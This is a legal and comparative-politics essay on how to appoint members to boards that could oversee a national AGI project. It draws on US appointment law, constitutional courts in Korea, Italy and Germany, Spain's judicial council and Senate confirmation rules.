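If a board only gathers information and gives advice, Congress can appoint its members in almost any way it likes. For example, congressional leaders choose some members of the Commission on Civil Rights. A 2026 bill would create a similar body on AI and jobs. According to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, it would include ten members of Congress. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would each appoint three, and the two minority leaders would each appoint two. Those ten would choose other members, including outside experts, and four deputy secretaries from the executive branch would sit without votes. The commission would have 13 months to deliver its final recommendations.

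This is the only lawful design that guarantees the opposition seats of its own choosing on a federal body. Its members might also be harder for the president to dismiss. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited the part of *Buckley* that deals with investigation.

The drawback is that the government can ignore everything the board recommends. On an AGI project, such a board could interview staff, examine test results and warn Congress about a secret change to the instructions that govern the systems, but it could not order anyone to reverse the change. Whether the warning came in time would depend on what access the statute gave the board and whether the project complied.

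### State bodies and interstate compacts

The Appointments Clause covers officers of the United States, not state or local officials. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, state officials can help administer a federal program without a federal appointment, as long as this does not make their job primarily federal. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed a financial oversight board for Puerto Rico on similar grounds, because the board's powers were mainly local even though Congress had created it.

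States can also create a joint body through an interstate compact, an agreement that usually needs the consent of Congress. The Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority's *Background on Ronald Reagan Washington National and Washington Dulles International Airports* describes the Authority as such a body. In 2018 another federal appeals court rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the Authority because it is not a federal body. Several appointing authorities still choose its directors, and their choices are binding, unlike a list of nominees.

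Few federal programs could use this route. An airport serves a region and can operate under a lease, but a national AGI project would use federal money, federal secrets and probably military authority, so its board would hold primarily federal power regardless of its label in the statute. Incorporating the project would not help much either. The Supreme Court decided whether Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government by looking at who had created and controlled it, and gave no weight to the statutory provision that it was not a government agency. A truly private body can take part in a federal program only under the authority of a federal agency.

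### The Federal Reserve Bank presidents

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US monetary policy, draws its members from two sources. Seven of its twelve votes belong to the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The other five belong to presidents of regional Reserve Banks. New York always has one of these votes, and the other eleven banks share the remaining four in rotation.

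Six directors of each Reserve Bank select its president. Commercial banks in the region elect three of the six, and the governors appoint the other three. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this lawful because the governors must approve the selection. The governors together are the head of a department, and since an 1867 case the Supreme Court has treated a department head's approval of a subordinate's choice as an appointment. The governors can keep rejecting candidates until they get one they want, and can fire a bank president at will. The boards of the Reserve Banks then decide which presidents take the rotating seats. The office believes this needs no further appointment, because setting monetary policy is closely related to a bank president's existing work.

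A 2018 bill would have put all twelve bank presidents on the committee, enough to outvote the seven governors. The office concluded that even then the presidents would be inferior officers, because the governors could still fire them.

Others are less comfortable with the arrangement. A district court upheld the committee in 1986 because it considered the bank presidents private individuals, a theory the office rejects. *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024) predicts that even the current Supreme Court would let the committee stand, but finds this hard to reconcile with some of what the Court has said about appointments and removal. *Arthrex*, decided two years after the office's opinion, adds to the difficulty because it stressed review of decisions. The governors can fire a bank president but cannot review the committee's vote. A new board would also lack the Federal Reserve's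 long history, which the Court relied on in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to protect the governors from removal at will.

A drafter could still borrow the approval rule by letting universities or national laboratories select some members of an AGI project board, subject to approval by presidentially appointed commissioners. This would bring in people the president did not pick. But it would give them little protection, because the president could replace the commissioners, and the new commissioners could then fire everyone else.

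### Testing a draft

Suppose a bill creates a permanent seven-member AGI project board. The board can stop the training of a new system and decide who may use it, and no official can overrule the board. The president appoints three members with the Senate's consent, the Senate's two party leaders appoint one each, and a federal appeals court appoints two.

All seven members are officers because they hold continuing seats on a board that can issue binding orders. They are principal officers because their only superior is the president, so only the president's three appointments are lawful.

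One fix is for the president to nominate all seven members, with a duty to consider names from the party leaders and the court. The board would keep its powers, but the president could reject every suggested name. Alternatively, Congress could put the board under a cabinet secretary who can overrule it and fire its members. The court might then keep its two appointments, but the party leaders would still lose theirs.

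Splitting the board in two looks better. The president and Senate would fill a board that makes the decisions, and congressional leaders of both parties would appoint a separate body to inspect the project and report on it. Although the inspectors could not stop a captured board, the president would not be able to choose them.

| What the board does | Status of its members | Who may appoint them |
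|---|---|---|
| Investigates, reports and recommends, with no legal effect | Not officers | Anyone Congress chooses, including its own leaders |
| Makes rules, decides cases, sues violators or vetoes government action, with no superior except the president | Principal officers | The president with the Senate |
| Has the same powers, but a principal officer can review its decisions and fire its members at will | Inferior officers | The president with the Senate, the president alone, a department head or a court, as Congress specifies |
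| Awards grants or signs contracts for the government | Unsettled; safest to treat them as officers | As in the two rows above, depending on supervision |
| Exercises mainly state or local powers under state law or an interstate compact | Not officers of the United States | Whoever the state law or compact names, but Congress cannot put its agents in control of federal powers |

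## Dividing the seats among several appointing authorities

On many constitutional courts outside the United States, the legislature and judges fill some of the seats, and the president cannot overrule their choices. The Appointments Clause forbids this arrangement on most U.S. federal boards.

Italy's Constitutional Court has fifteen judges. According to the court's *The Structure of the Court*, the president of the republic chooses five, a joint session of parliament elects five, and senior judges elect five from among themselves, law professors and experienced lawyers. Parliament needs a supermajority, so the governing parties usually have to make a deal with the opposition. When a judge leaves early, the authority that chose them also chooses the successor.

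South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine justices. The president, the National Assembly and the chief justice of the Supreme Court choose three each. The president formally appoints all nine but has no right to refuse the six chosen by the other two, according to *A Critical Review on Composition of the Constitutional Court of Korea* (Jeon, 2024), which also describes the other courts in this table.

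| Court | Seats | Who chooses | Does one authority need another's agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 15 | President 5, parliament 5, senior judges 5 | No |
| South Korea | 9 | President 3, National Assembly 3, chief justice 3 | No, though the president signs every appointment |
| Bulgaria | 12 | President 4, National Assembly 4, judges of the two supreme courts 4 | No |
| Spain | 12 | Lower house 4, upper house 4, government 2, judicial council 2 | No, though the king signs every appointment |
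| Mongolia | 9 | President, parliament and supreme court nominate 3 each | Yes, parliament appoints all nine |

### Separate seats and joint seats

Jeon points out that under the Korean model, each of the three branches of government acts alone and none can veto another's choice, even though the arrangement looks like cooperation. In American federal appointments, by contrast, the president and the Senate must agree on every seat.

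When each authority fills its own seats, a faction's opponents are guaranteed some members on the board if they control even one authority. But nothing pushes an authority towards a moderate candidate. When authorities must agree on who fills a seat, they are pushed towards moderates because each side can reject the other's partisans. However, either side can also keep the seat empty.

If three authorities each fill three seats on a nine-member board, a faction must control at least two of them to get a five-seat majority. If it has an independent chance *p* of controlling each one, it controls all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Its chance of a majority is therefore 2.7 + 18.9 = 21.6 percent when *p* is 30 percent, and 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4 percent when *p* is 70 percent.

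| Who fills the nine seats | Chance of choosing a majority if *p* = 30% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority fills all nine | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Three authorities fill three each | 21.6% | 50% | 78.4% |
| The same, but two rival parties take one each of the legislature's seats and a neutral member takes the third | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| Three authorities must agree on every seat | 2.7% | 12.5% | 34.3% |

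Dividing the seats among several appointing authorities makes a board harder for a weak faction to take over but easier for a dominant one, which is usually the faction a drafter has most reason to fear.

Sharing the legislature's seats between the parties works better. A faction that controls one of the other two authorities then has only four seats, three from that authority and one from the legislature, so it must control both for a majority. Joint seats look better still, but they let a faction that controls any one authority block every appointment. The chance that a faction can do this is 65.7 percent when *p* is 30 percent and 97.3 percent when *p* is 70 percent.

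All these figures assume that control of each authority is independent of control of the others. In practice, one election may decide who controls two of them. If the same party always wins all three, dividing the seats has no effect, and the faction's chance is *p* again.

### Who chooses the third authority

Under the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, the president appoints the chief justice with the Assembly's consent. A party that holds both the presidency and the Assembly when that post falls vacant can therefore influence all nine seats on the Constitutional Court. If the chief justice always followed the president's wishes, the president would in effect fill six seats, and dividing the appointments would give no protection.

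Jeon traces the rule to the authoritarian constitution of 1972, which gave the choice to the chief justice alone. The 1960 constitution had given three seats to the Supreme Court as a whole, but a military coup the next year prevented the new court from opening. Jeon suspects that the 1972 drafters wanted to make presidential influence easier, since one person is easier to pressure than a full bench. The democratic constitution of 1987 kept the rule.

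In 2018 the Supreme Court set up a committee to recommend at least three candidates for each seat the chief justice fills, but the chief justice is not legally required to choose one of them. In Italy, senior judges fill their share of the seats by vote, so a president has no single person to pressure.

An authority free of party politics may still have its own reasons to want a weak board. The Korean Supreme Court, for example, competes with the Constitutional Court for standing as the country's highest court. Jeon describes internal documents, revealed during the prosecution of a former chief justice, which confirmed that the Supreme Court could use its appointment power to weaken its rival by sending it lower-profile judges.

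### South Korea's crisis of 2024–2025

Since 1988 the main Korean parties have by custom shared out the three seats that the Assembly fills. Usually the ruling party and the largest opposition party each pick one, and they agree on the third. A simple majority of the Assembly can still legally elect all three. In 1994 a ruling party with more than two-thirds of the Assembly insisted on picking two, and did.

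The custom broke down in October 2024, when the terms of the Assembly's three justices were about to end. The opposition Democratic Party refused to follow it (The Korea Times, *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis*, 2024), and the parties could not agree on how many candidates each would propose. The law required seven justices to hear a case, and only six would remain.

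Three days before the vacancies, the court suspended its own quorum rule at the request of the head of the broadcasting regulator, who faced an impeachment case. The unanimous decision applied only to vacancies caused by expired terms, and only until the justices decided whether the rule was constitutional, according to The Asia Business Daily. The suspension kept the court open, but a regulator whose quorum was set by statute could not have suspended its own rule.

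On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. Removing a president takes six votes, however many justices are sitting. The court had six justices at the time, so a single dissent would have returned Yoon to office. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the justices disagreed about whether six of them should give a final ruling.

The Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, now quickly chose three justices. But their appointments needed the president's signature, supposedly a formality, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo was now acting president. Han refused to appoint anyone until the two main parties agreed (Won 2025, *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*). The Assembly impeached him on 27 December, which suspended him too.

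The next acting president, finance minister Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three on 31 December, one from each main party's recommendations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Acting president appoints 2 Constitutional Court justices* (2024). He left out Ma Eun-hyuk, another opposition choice, because he saw no agreement between the parties. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Assembly's speaker then published documents and remarks by both parties' leaders to show that they had agreed on all three.

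Yoon would have needed four dissents to stay in office if all nine justices had been seated. Because one seat was empty, he needed only three, which is the number of seats each authority fills.

On 27 February 2025 all eight justices ruled that Choi had violated the Assembly's right to choose members of the court. The ruling set no deadline for him to act, as International IDEA's *Constitutional Court rules acting president had duty to fill court vacancy* (2025) notes, and Choi never appointed Ma. On 24 March the court rejected Han's impeachment. JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reported that four justices found his earlier refusal unconstitutional but not serious enough to remove him. Han returned as acting president and did not immediately appoint Ma either.

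The court removed Yoon on 4 April by eight votes to none. Four days later Han appointed Ma, almost six months after the seat fell vacant. He also named justices for two of the president's seats, which were due to open on 18 April. Won describes one of them as a lifelong friend of Yoon who was under police investigation over the martial law declaration. The court, with Ma now sitting, unanimously suspended both appointments on 16 April, leaving the seats for the president to be elected in June.

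Divided appointment helped keep Yoon from controlling the court, because he had no right to choose six of the nine justices. The length of terms also mattered. Justices serve six years and presidents five, and Yoon's liberal predecessor, Moon Jae-in, had chosen two of the three justices in the president's seats. Yoon had personally chosen only one of the eight justices who removed him.

Dividing the seats also created the original weakness, because the court fell below its quorum when one authority failed to fill its third. Italy could face the same problem, since its court needs eleven judges and would have only ten if parliament filled none of its five seats. According to the Italian Constitutional Court, disagreement in parliament helped delay the first full court until 1955, seven years after the constitution took effect.

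After the Assembly made its choices, two acting presidents treated the ceremonial step of signing the appointments as a veto. The court could declare this unlawful but could not fill the seat. According to JURIST's *Ex-South Korea leader Choi Sang-mok indicted in connection with martial law declaration* (2025), prosecutors charged both men with dereliction of duty in December 2025. The charges came long after the appointments could have affected the trial.

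A drafter can avoid this by removing the signature requirement. The statute could provide that a person the legislature selects takes office on a stated date, without any further act by the president. It should also specify whether an acting president may fill the president's own seats.

### Loyal delegates

Critics of divided appointment argue that each of the three authorities appoints someone loyal, so the board's members act as delegates of whoever chose them. Jeon takes this objection seriously, noting that Korean presidents have a strong reason to choose friends because they know the court may one day try their own impeachment, and that parties choose lawyers who share their ideology. Jeon also cites Lee Epstein and Eric Posner's finding that US Supreme Court justices tend to favor the president who appointed them.

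The Korean impeachments are evidence on the other side. In 2017 both justices whom President Park Geun-hye had appointed voted to remove her. In 2025 Yoon's appointee, Cheong Hyung-sik, and the justice whom Yoon's own party had recommended both joined the unanimous ruling against him. A random draw had put Cheong in charge of the case, according to The Korea Times' *Conservative justice to lead Yoon's impeachment trial* (2024).

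These are extreme cases, though, and the evidence against Yoon may have made it hard for a loyal justice to vote to keep him in office. Han's case was closer, and the votes looked more partisan. The justice recommended by the Democratic Party was the only one to support his removal, while the ruling party's choice and Yoon's appointee found no grounds for it, according to The Standard's *Profiles of South Korea*.

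The Italian Constitutional Court says it has no groups or "parties", which it attributes to long terms and the habit of deciding together. Unlike judges on Korea's constitutional court, its judges cannot serve a second term, so they have no reason to seek reappointment by pleasing whoever chose them. The court has an interest in presenting itself as independent, but the incentives it describes are real.

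Divided appointment has some value even if the critics are right. Three loyal delegates cannot outvote six members they do not control, so they have to win votes from outside their delegation. Their loyalty mainly harms the quality of the board's decisions, which may become bargains between blocs. The board is captured only if one faction controls two of the delegations, and loyalty then makes the capture much worse because no delegate will vote against the faction.

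### What comparisons between countries show

A drafter cannot learn from individual cases whether appointment rules usually work. Researchers have compared the formal protections for judges with how independently courts behave in practice. Some found no relationship, and others found a close one.

Tom Ginsburg, who developed the insurance theory of constitutional courts, and James Melton tried to explain the conflict by using a larger dataset and testing whether protections work in combination (*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter*, 2014). Of the formal protections they examined, only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and they did so in combination. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive.

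The US president can now fire the members of most federal boards at will, so for those boards a statute can control only how members are selected. The finding gives little reason to expect selection rules to achieve much alone.

This evidence is weaker on the choice between separate and joint seats. Melton and Ginsburg count selection as protected if a judicial council or at least two other actors take part, so their measure does not distinguish three authorities with their own seats from two that must agree on every seat. The data also concern judges, and the public may not expect the same independence of regulators. Countries also choose their own constitutions, and a government that already tolerates independent judges may be more willing to write these rules down. In that case, the rules would appear to produce independence that would have existed without them.

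### An inspection body for an AGI project

In the United States, the natural place to divide seats among appointing authorities is the advisory inspection body that could sit alongside an AGI project board, because Congress may let its own leaders appoint that body's members. Suppose the speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders each appoint two inspectors. In a two-party Congress, each party holds one of these four posts in each chamber, so each always fills four of the eight seats, whoever wins the elections.

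Small changes in how seats are divided can undo the balance between parties. The 2026 bill for a commission on AI and jobs gives majority leaders more seats to fill than minority leaders, so a party that won both chambers would fill six of the ten seats that congressional leaders control.

Dividing the seats equally can produce tied votes among the inspectors, which a ninth member could break. Whoever chooses that member will often decide what the body reports, so the choice should not belong to anyone the president or one party's leaders can replace. A scientific academy might be suitable if it has no contracts with the project. An academy with such contracts could have as much reason to want weak inspectors as the Korean chief justice had to want a weak Constitutional Court.

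## Choosing the vote needed to appoint, and a rule for when it fails

A simple majority in South Korea's National Assembly can fill all three of the Assembly's seats on the Constitutional Court with its own choices. A supermajority rule prevents this by giving a large minority a veto. Just over 40 percent of the votes can block an appointment under a three-fifths rule, and just over a third under a two-thirds rule.

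Parties that can veto each other's candidates may settle on a moderate or trade seats so that each gets some of its own people. If they do neither, nobody new joins the board. The outcome depends heavily on what each party can expect without a deal.

### Bargaining over a seat

Suppose a governing party and an opposition party must agree on who fills one seat. Each party values its own loyalist at 10, the other party's loyalist at 0 and a moderate at 6. A party will accept the moderate only if it expects less than 6 from refusing.

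| What happens without agreement | Worth to the government | Worth to the opposition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seat stays empty, which hurts both | 2 | 2 | A moderate |
| The seat stays empty, and the government wants the board idle | 7 | 1 | The government blocks |
| The old member, an opposition loyalist, stays on | 0 | 10 | The opposition blocks |
| The government's simple majority can appoint after a delay | 9 | 0 | The government waits |
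| A lottery between one loyalist from each side | 5 | 5 | A moderate |

The voting threshold is the same in every row, so a two-thirds rule is incomplete unless the drafter also decides what happens when the vote fails.

With two vacancies, the parties can also trade, with each filling one seat. Each party would then get a total of 10, but two moderates would be worth 12 to each party, so both would prefer the moderates. If a moderate were worth only 4 to each party, two would be worth 8 and the parties would rather trade. Trades are easiest when several seats fall vacant together. Staggered terms make them harder because one party has to trust the other to return the favor years later.

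### Germany's two-thirds rule

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has two panels of eight judges. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, chooses half of each panel, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, chooses the other half. Each chamber needs a two-thirds majority to elect a judge. In the Bundestag, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of more than half of all members, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News.

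The parties have mostly used their vetoes to trade seats. OSW's *Germany* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, describes private negotiations in which the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) shared out most of the nominations. They let the Greens and the liberal FDP name one judge each, which secured a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The trade extends to the court's presidency, which alternates between CDU and SPD nominees, according to Corte Costituzionale's *Il Bundestag elegge tre nuovi giudici costituzionali* (2025), written by the research staff of Italy's constitutional court.

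A party with the right to nominate has reason to pick someone its rivals can tolerate, because its candidate is not guaranteed to win. Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, vice-president of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, linked the two-thirds rule to pluralism on the court in a February 2026 interview, summarized in Corte Costituzionale's *Intervista alla nuova Vice Presidente del Tribunale costituzionale federale Ann-Katrin Kaufhold* (2026). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the court, objects to letting individual parties propose candidates. According to Kirsch's *Neue Richter in Karlsruhe ins Amt eingeführt*, he wants the Bundestag's selection committee to agree on names confidentially instead.

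### The December 2024 amendment

Until the end of 2024, a simple majority in parliament could change most of the rules on the composition of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A constitutional amendment then fixed the number of judges, their single twelve-year term and the rule that they stay on until a successor takes over. According to Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, the Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December with 600 of its 733 members in favor, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day.

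The amendment left the two-thirds rule in ordinary law. In January 2024, two former judges of the court, Gabriele Britz and Michael Eichberger, had warned in an article quoted in a Bundestag document that a simple majority could abolish the rule. Moving it into the constitution would have prevented this, but it would also have made a blockage harder to end. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a minority blocking appointments could also have blocked any attempt to lower the threshold.

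Parliament added a fallback rule instead. If the responsible chamber does not fill a seat, the amendment allows the other chamber to fill it (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024). A companion bill contains the details (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes*, 2024).

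The responsible chamber has two months from the end of a judge's term to elect a successor. If it elects nobody, the court proposes candidates, whom the chamber may ignore. Three months after that proposal, either chamber may elect a judge, and the first to do so fills the seat. The drafters allowed about a month for the court to make its proposal, so the responsible chamber has roughly six months before the other chamber can act.

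Two details make this harder to abuse. The responsible chamber is supposed to ask the court for names, but the court may propose them unasked, so the chamber cannot delay the process by not asking. The new judge also counts as the choice of the chamber that failed to act, so that chamber fills the seat when it next becomes vacant.

The two-thirds requirement applies in the second chamber too, so the fallback helps only if the parties blocking an appointment in one chamber are weaker in the other. A party with more than a third of the votes in both chambers could still block every appointment.

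### The failed vote of July 2025

In the summer of 2025, the Bundestag had three seats to fill. Under the parties' agreement, the CDU/CSU named one candidate and the SPD named two, and the selection committee approved all three. But many CDU/CSU members would not vote for Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD, mainly because she supported more liberal abortion laws. The Bundestag postponed all three elections at the last minute.

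The SPD accused its coalition partner, the CDU/CSU, of breaking the agreement, but a two-thirds rule exists partly so that a large group can refuse a candidate it finds unacceptable. The more obvious failure was that the CDU/CSU's leaders had promised votes they did not have. Until 2015, the selection committee elected judges, so a deal among party leaders was enough. Since then, the whole Bundestag has voted by secret ballot, which makes such deals harder to enforce. A drafter who wants the full legislature to vote should leave time for parties to consult their members before names become public.

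Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and the SPD nominated Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge. According to the Bundestag's official minutes (2025), 613 members voted on 25 September, so a two-thirds majority was 409. Emmenegger received 446 votes, Kaufhold 440 and the CDU/CSU's candidate, Günter Spinner, 424.

The delay did little harm to the court because the outgoing judges stayed on. Josef Christ, whom Spinner replaced, had served almost ten months beyond his term. Neither party gained much from waiting, since the CDU/CSU had nominated Christ and the SPD had nominated Doris König, whom Emmenegger replaced.

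It is unclear whether the fallback made the Bundestag act sooner. The court had proposed Spinner in May, so under the statute the Bundesrat could have filled that seat from about late August. inSüdthüringen's *Bundesverfassungsgericht* reported before the July vote that handing the choice to the Bundesrat would embarrass the coalition, and that the Bundestag's president had warned against it. But the Bundesrat did not step in, and Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew before it could have done so.

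### Parties outside the bargain

The CDU/CSU and the SPD once had enough votes to elect judges by themselves. As both lost seats, they came to need the Greens, and since the 2025 election the three together have not had enough votes.

| Bundestag elected in | Total seats | Two-thirds of all seats | CDU/CSU and SPD | CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 631 | 421 | 504 | 567 |
| 2021 | 736 | 491 | 403 | 521 |
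| 2025 | 630 | 420 | 328 | 413 |

The 2025 election gave 152 seats to the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and 64 to the socialist Left party. Neither had a share in the nominations. The AfD could not block an appointment alone, but the other parties refused to work with it, so the 420 votes needed had to come from the remaining 478 members. An appointment would fail if more than 58 of them withheld their votes. The Left and the Greens each had more members than that, so both gained a veto. Eulerpool News' *Bundestag votes today on new constitutional judges* (2025) put the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens together seven votes short of 420.

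The shortfall is smaller when members stay away, because the rule counts votes cast. On 25 September, 413 votes would have been just enough.

The Left asked for talks and for a right to propose future candidates. It had a veto, but a veto gives a party little bargaining power if everyone knows the party will not use it. Refusing would mostly have hurt SPD candidates whom the Left preferred to the likely alternatives. On the eve of the September election, a commentary in the newspaper taz praised the Left's reliability and judged that a right to propose was still far off.

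In the eastern state of Thuringia, an excluded party, the AfD, can block appointments by itself. It won 32 of the 88 seats in the state parliament in 2024, leaving the other parties with 56, three short of two-thirds. inSüdthüringen's *Heikle Mehrheitssuche* describes those parties' search for a package deal on vacant posts that might include an AfD judge on the state's constitutional court. The AfD's candidate was the lawyer who had defended its state leader, Björn Höcke, in criminal trials. A Social Democratic spokeswoman was willing to accept a suitable AfD judge, but the Left ruled out voting for any AfD judge.

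Alexander Thiele, a constitutional lawyer whom Kirsch interviewed, thinks parties cannot pass over the AfD forever, and notes that the Greens and FDP also had to wait for a share. But a supermajority rule counts a party's votes even if that party does not want the board to survive. Including a hostile party puts its people on the board, while excluding it can leave seats unfilled. A drafter should therefore calculate which parties could block appointments after a bad election, and how many seats they would demand in return for their votes.

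### Spain's long blockage

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints senior judges and disciplines judges of all ranks. It has 20 members, who serve five years and elect a president. Each chamber of parliament chooses ten by a three-fifths vote, so in practice the Socialist Party and the conservative People's Party have had to agree.

The council's term ended in December 2018. The two parties had already agreed that Manuel Marchena, a conservative judge, would become president. The deal collapsed after newspapers published a message in which a People's Party senator boasted that it would let his party control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". Marchena withdrew, and the old council stayed in office for more than five and a half years.

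The council's members had taken office in 2013, when the People's Party had a majority in parliament, and most were conservatives. The party could therefore keep a friendly council by refusing to agree on a new one, which is the case in the third row of the bargaining table. German judges also stay on after their terms, but the holdovers there came from both sides.

The People's Party also had a principled argument that judges should elect the twelve council members who must be judges, in line with European standards. The European Commission supported that change but wanted Spain to renew the council first.

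In 2020 the parties in the Socialist-led government tried to make refusal less attractive by proposing that an absolute majority could elect the twelve judges if the three-fifths vote failed. They dropped the bill after European institutions criticized it. The bill would have ended the blockage by removing the opposition's veto, but the supermajority rule existed to give the opposition that veto.

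A 2021 law instead barred a council whose term had expired from making most senior appointments. In the bargaining example, this might have reduced the old council's value to the opposition from 10 to perhaps 7, which is still more than a moderate is worth. Much of the harm fell on the courts, and by 2024 more than a quarter of the Supreme Court's seats were empty. The law soon inconvenienced the government too, because it shares responsibility with the council for filling four seats on the Constitutional Court. In 2022 parliament restored the council's power to choose two of those four judges.

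The parties finally signed an agreement in Brussels on 25 June 2024, after mediation by Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had threatened to take more powers from the council if they did not reach a deal by the end of that month. Each party proposed ten members, and both chambers elected them in July. The parties also agreed that the new council would need a three-fifths vote for senior appointments, so neither group of ten could make them alone.

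The parties traded seats and showed no sign of preferring moderates. They left their original disagreement unresolved and asked the council to propose a new method for electing its judicial members. In 2025 the council sent parliament two competing models. Mediation can help end a blockage, but a drafter cannot count on an outside body having as much influence as the Commission has in Spain.

### The US Senate's 2013 change

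The US Senate confirms nominees by simple majority, but until 2013, 60 of the 100 senators usually had to agree to end debate before that vote could be held. A united minority of 41 could therefore block a president's nominee.

The minority party used this power to secure seats on federal boards. By custom, its Senate leader recommended candidates for those seats, and the Senate often confirmed them together with the president's choices. In July 2013, the Senate confirmed three Democrats and two Republicans to the National Labor Relations Board on the same day. No statute reserves any of that board's seats for the minority party, so the Republicans got their two seats through custom and the threat of delay.

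The threshold also helped senators who objected to the agency itself. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block anyone nominated to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress replaced its single director with a board and made other changes. A supermajority rule allows this kind of pressure whenever an agency cannot work properly without new appointees.

On 21 November 2013 the Senate's Democratic majority won a 52 to 48 vote to let a simple majority end debate on all nominees except those to the Supreme Court. Republicans removed that exception in 2017. The minority could still delay nominees by using up floor time, and the custom of pairing nominees from the two parties continued for a time. In April 2018 the Senate confirmed five FTC commissioners together, two of them Democrats. But in the autumn of 2025 the Republican majority began confirming large groups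 of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote, which removed much of the minority's remaining power to delay.

A president with a Senate majority can now fill the seats allotted to his own party and nominate nobody for the others. The old threshold might not have prevented this on a board without a quorum requirement, because the president's allies can run such a board without the other members. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also agree to pair nominees from both parties and then fire the minority party's appointees.

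Congress cannot easily restore the 60-vote threshold by writing it into a board's statute. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a later Senate majority could ignore the requirement when confirming members whom the president and Senate must appoint. In 2013, a majority lowered the threshold by adopting a new reading of an existing rule.

### Fallback rules and how to game them

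Every fallback rule gives some party a reason to wait until it applies. The drafter should ask who would gain if the normal procedure failed, and adjust the rule until nobody would gain much.

| Fallback | How a party can exploit it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The old member stays on | A party that likes the old member rejects every successor | End the extension after a few months |
| Another chamber appoints | A party that is stronger there waits for the deadline | Require the same supermajority in both chambers |
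| A court or professional body proposes names | Parties ignore a list that is not binding; if it is binding, the body can favor its own circle | Start a deadline with the list, and let each side strike names |
| Lottery | Each side enters its most partisan candidate | Let each side strike names before the draw |
| A lower threshold after a deadline | The majority stalls until it can act alone | Lower the threshold only slightly |
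| The nominee takes office unless the legislature votes no in time | The nominee's allies prevent a vote | Guarantee a vote, and count only days when the legislature is sitting |

Italy lowers the threshold slightly when its parliament fails to elect a constitutional judge. The first three ballots require two-thirds of parliament's members, and later ballots require three-fifths. The governing parties rarely have three-fifths alone, so the opposition usually keeps its influence.

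A lottery helps because neither party can predict who will win. In the bargaining example, the lottery is worth 5 to each side, so both would rather agree on a moderate worth 6. If the parties dislike moderates enough to value them at 4, both will choose the lottery and the board will get a loyalist. Letting each side remove names first makes the lottery safer, though whoever draws up the list still has considerable influence.

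German lawmakers gave the responsible chamber about six months so it would have a fair chance to agree. That delay is tolerable when outgoing judges stay on and cases can wait, but an AGI project would need much shorter deadlines.

### Choosing a ninth inspector

Congress cannot pass a statute that lets someone else choose principal officers when the president fails to act, so it has few options for a fallback on an AGI project board that can issue orders. It has far more options for the advisory inspection body.

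Suppose the eight inspectors, four from each side, must elect the ninth themselves. If a candidate needs six votes to win, at least two must come from each side. But tied votes stop critical reports, so the president's party may have no reason to agree on anyone.

The statute could give the inspectors 30 days. After that, a scientific academy with no contracts on the project would publish five names, and each side would have a week to strike two. At least one name would always remain, and if there were more, a public draw would choose among them. A side that missed the deadline would lose its right to strike, so it could not delay the appointment by refusing to take part. The academy should submit its list before the first vacancy and update it every year, so that nobody can hold up the appointment by pressuring the academy once a dispute has begun.

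## Writing a party-balance cap, and the evidence on whether it works

Most party-balance caps in federal law follow wording that Congress first used in 1882 for a five-member commission that kept polygamists from voting or running for office in Utah. No more than three members could belong to one party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018) note in *Partisan Balance with Bite* that more than half of multi-member federal agencies now have a cap, although it is unclear why Congress wanted the first few.

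The usual wording only limits how many members may come from any one party. It does not name any party or reserve seats for the opposition, so a Republican president who has filled three of five seats with Republicans could give the other two to independents or libertarians. It also does not require the president to fill those two seats, define party membership, or set a penalty for exceeding the cap. Feinstein and Hemel found no president who openly broke a cap, and no case in which anyone asked a court to cancel a board's decision because too many members came from one party.

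### How members of the Commission on Civil Rights opened two seats

The president appoints four of the eight members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body, and congressional leaders appoint the rest. By law, no more than four members may "at any one time" belong to the same party.

In 2003 and 2004, two Republican members changed their registration to independent. That made room under the cap, and in December 2004 President George W. Bush added two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had been until recently. The Office of Legal Counsel approved, reasoning that only the other members' affiliation "at the time the new member is appointed" mattered. On this reading, a member could leave a party shortly before an appointment and perhaps rejoin soon afterwards, though the words "at any one time" suggest that the cap applies continuously.

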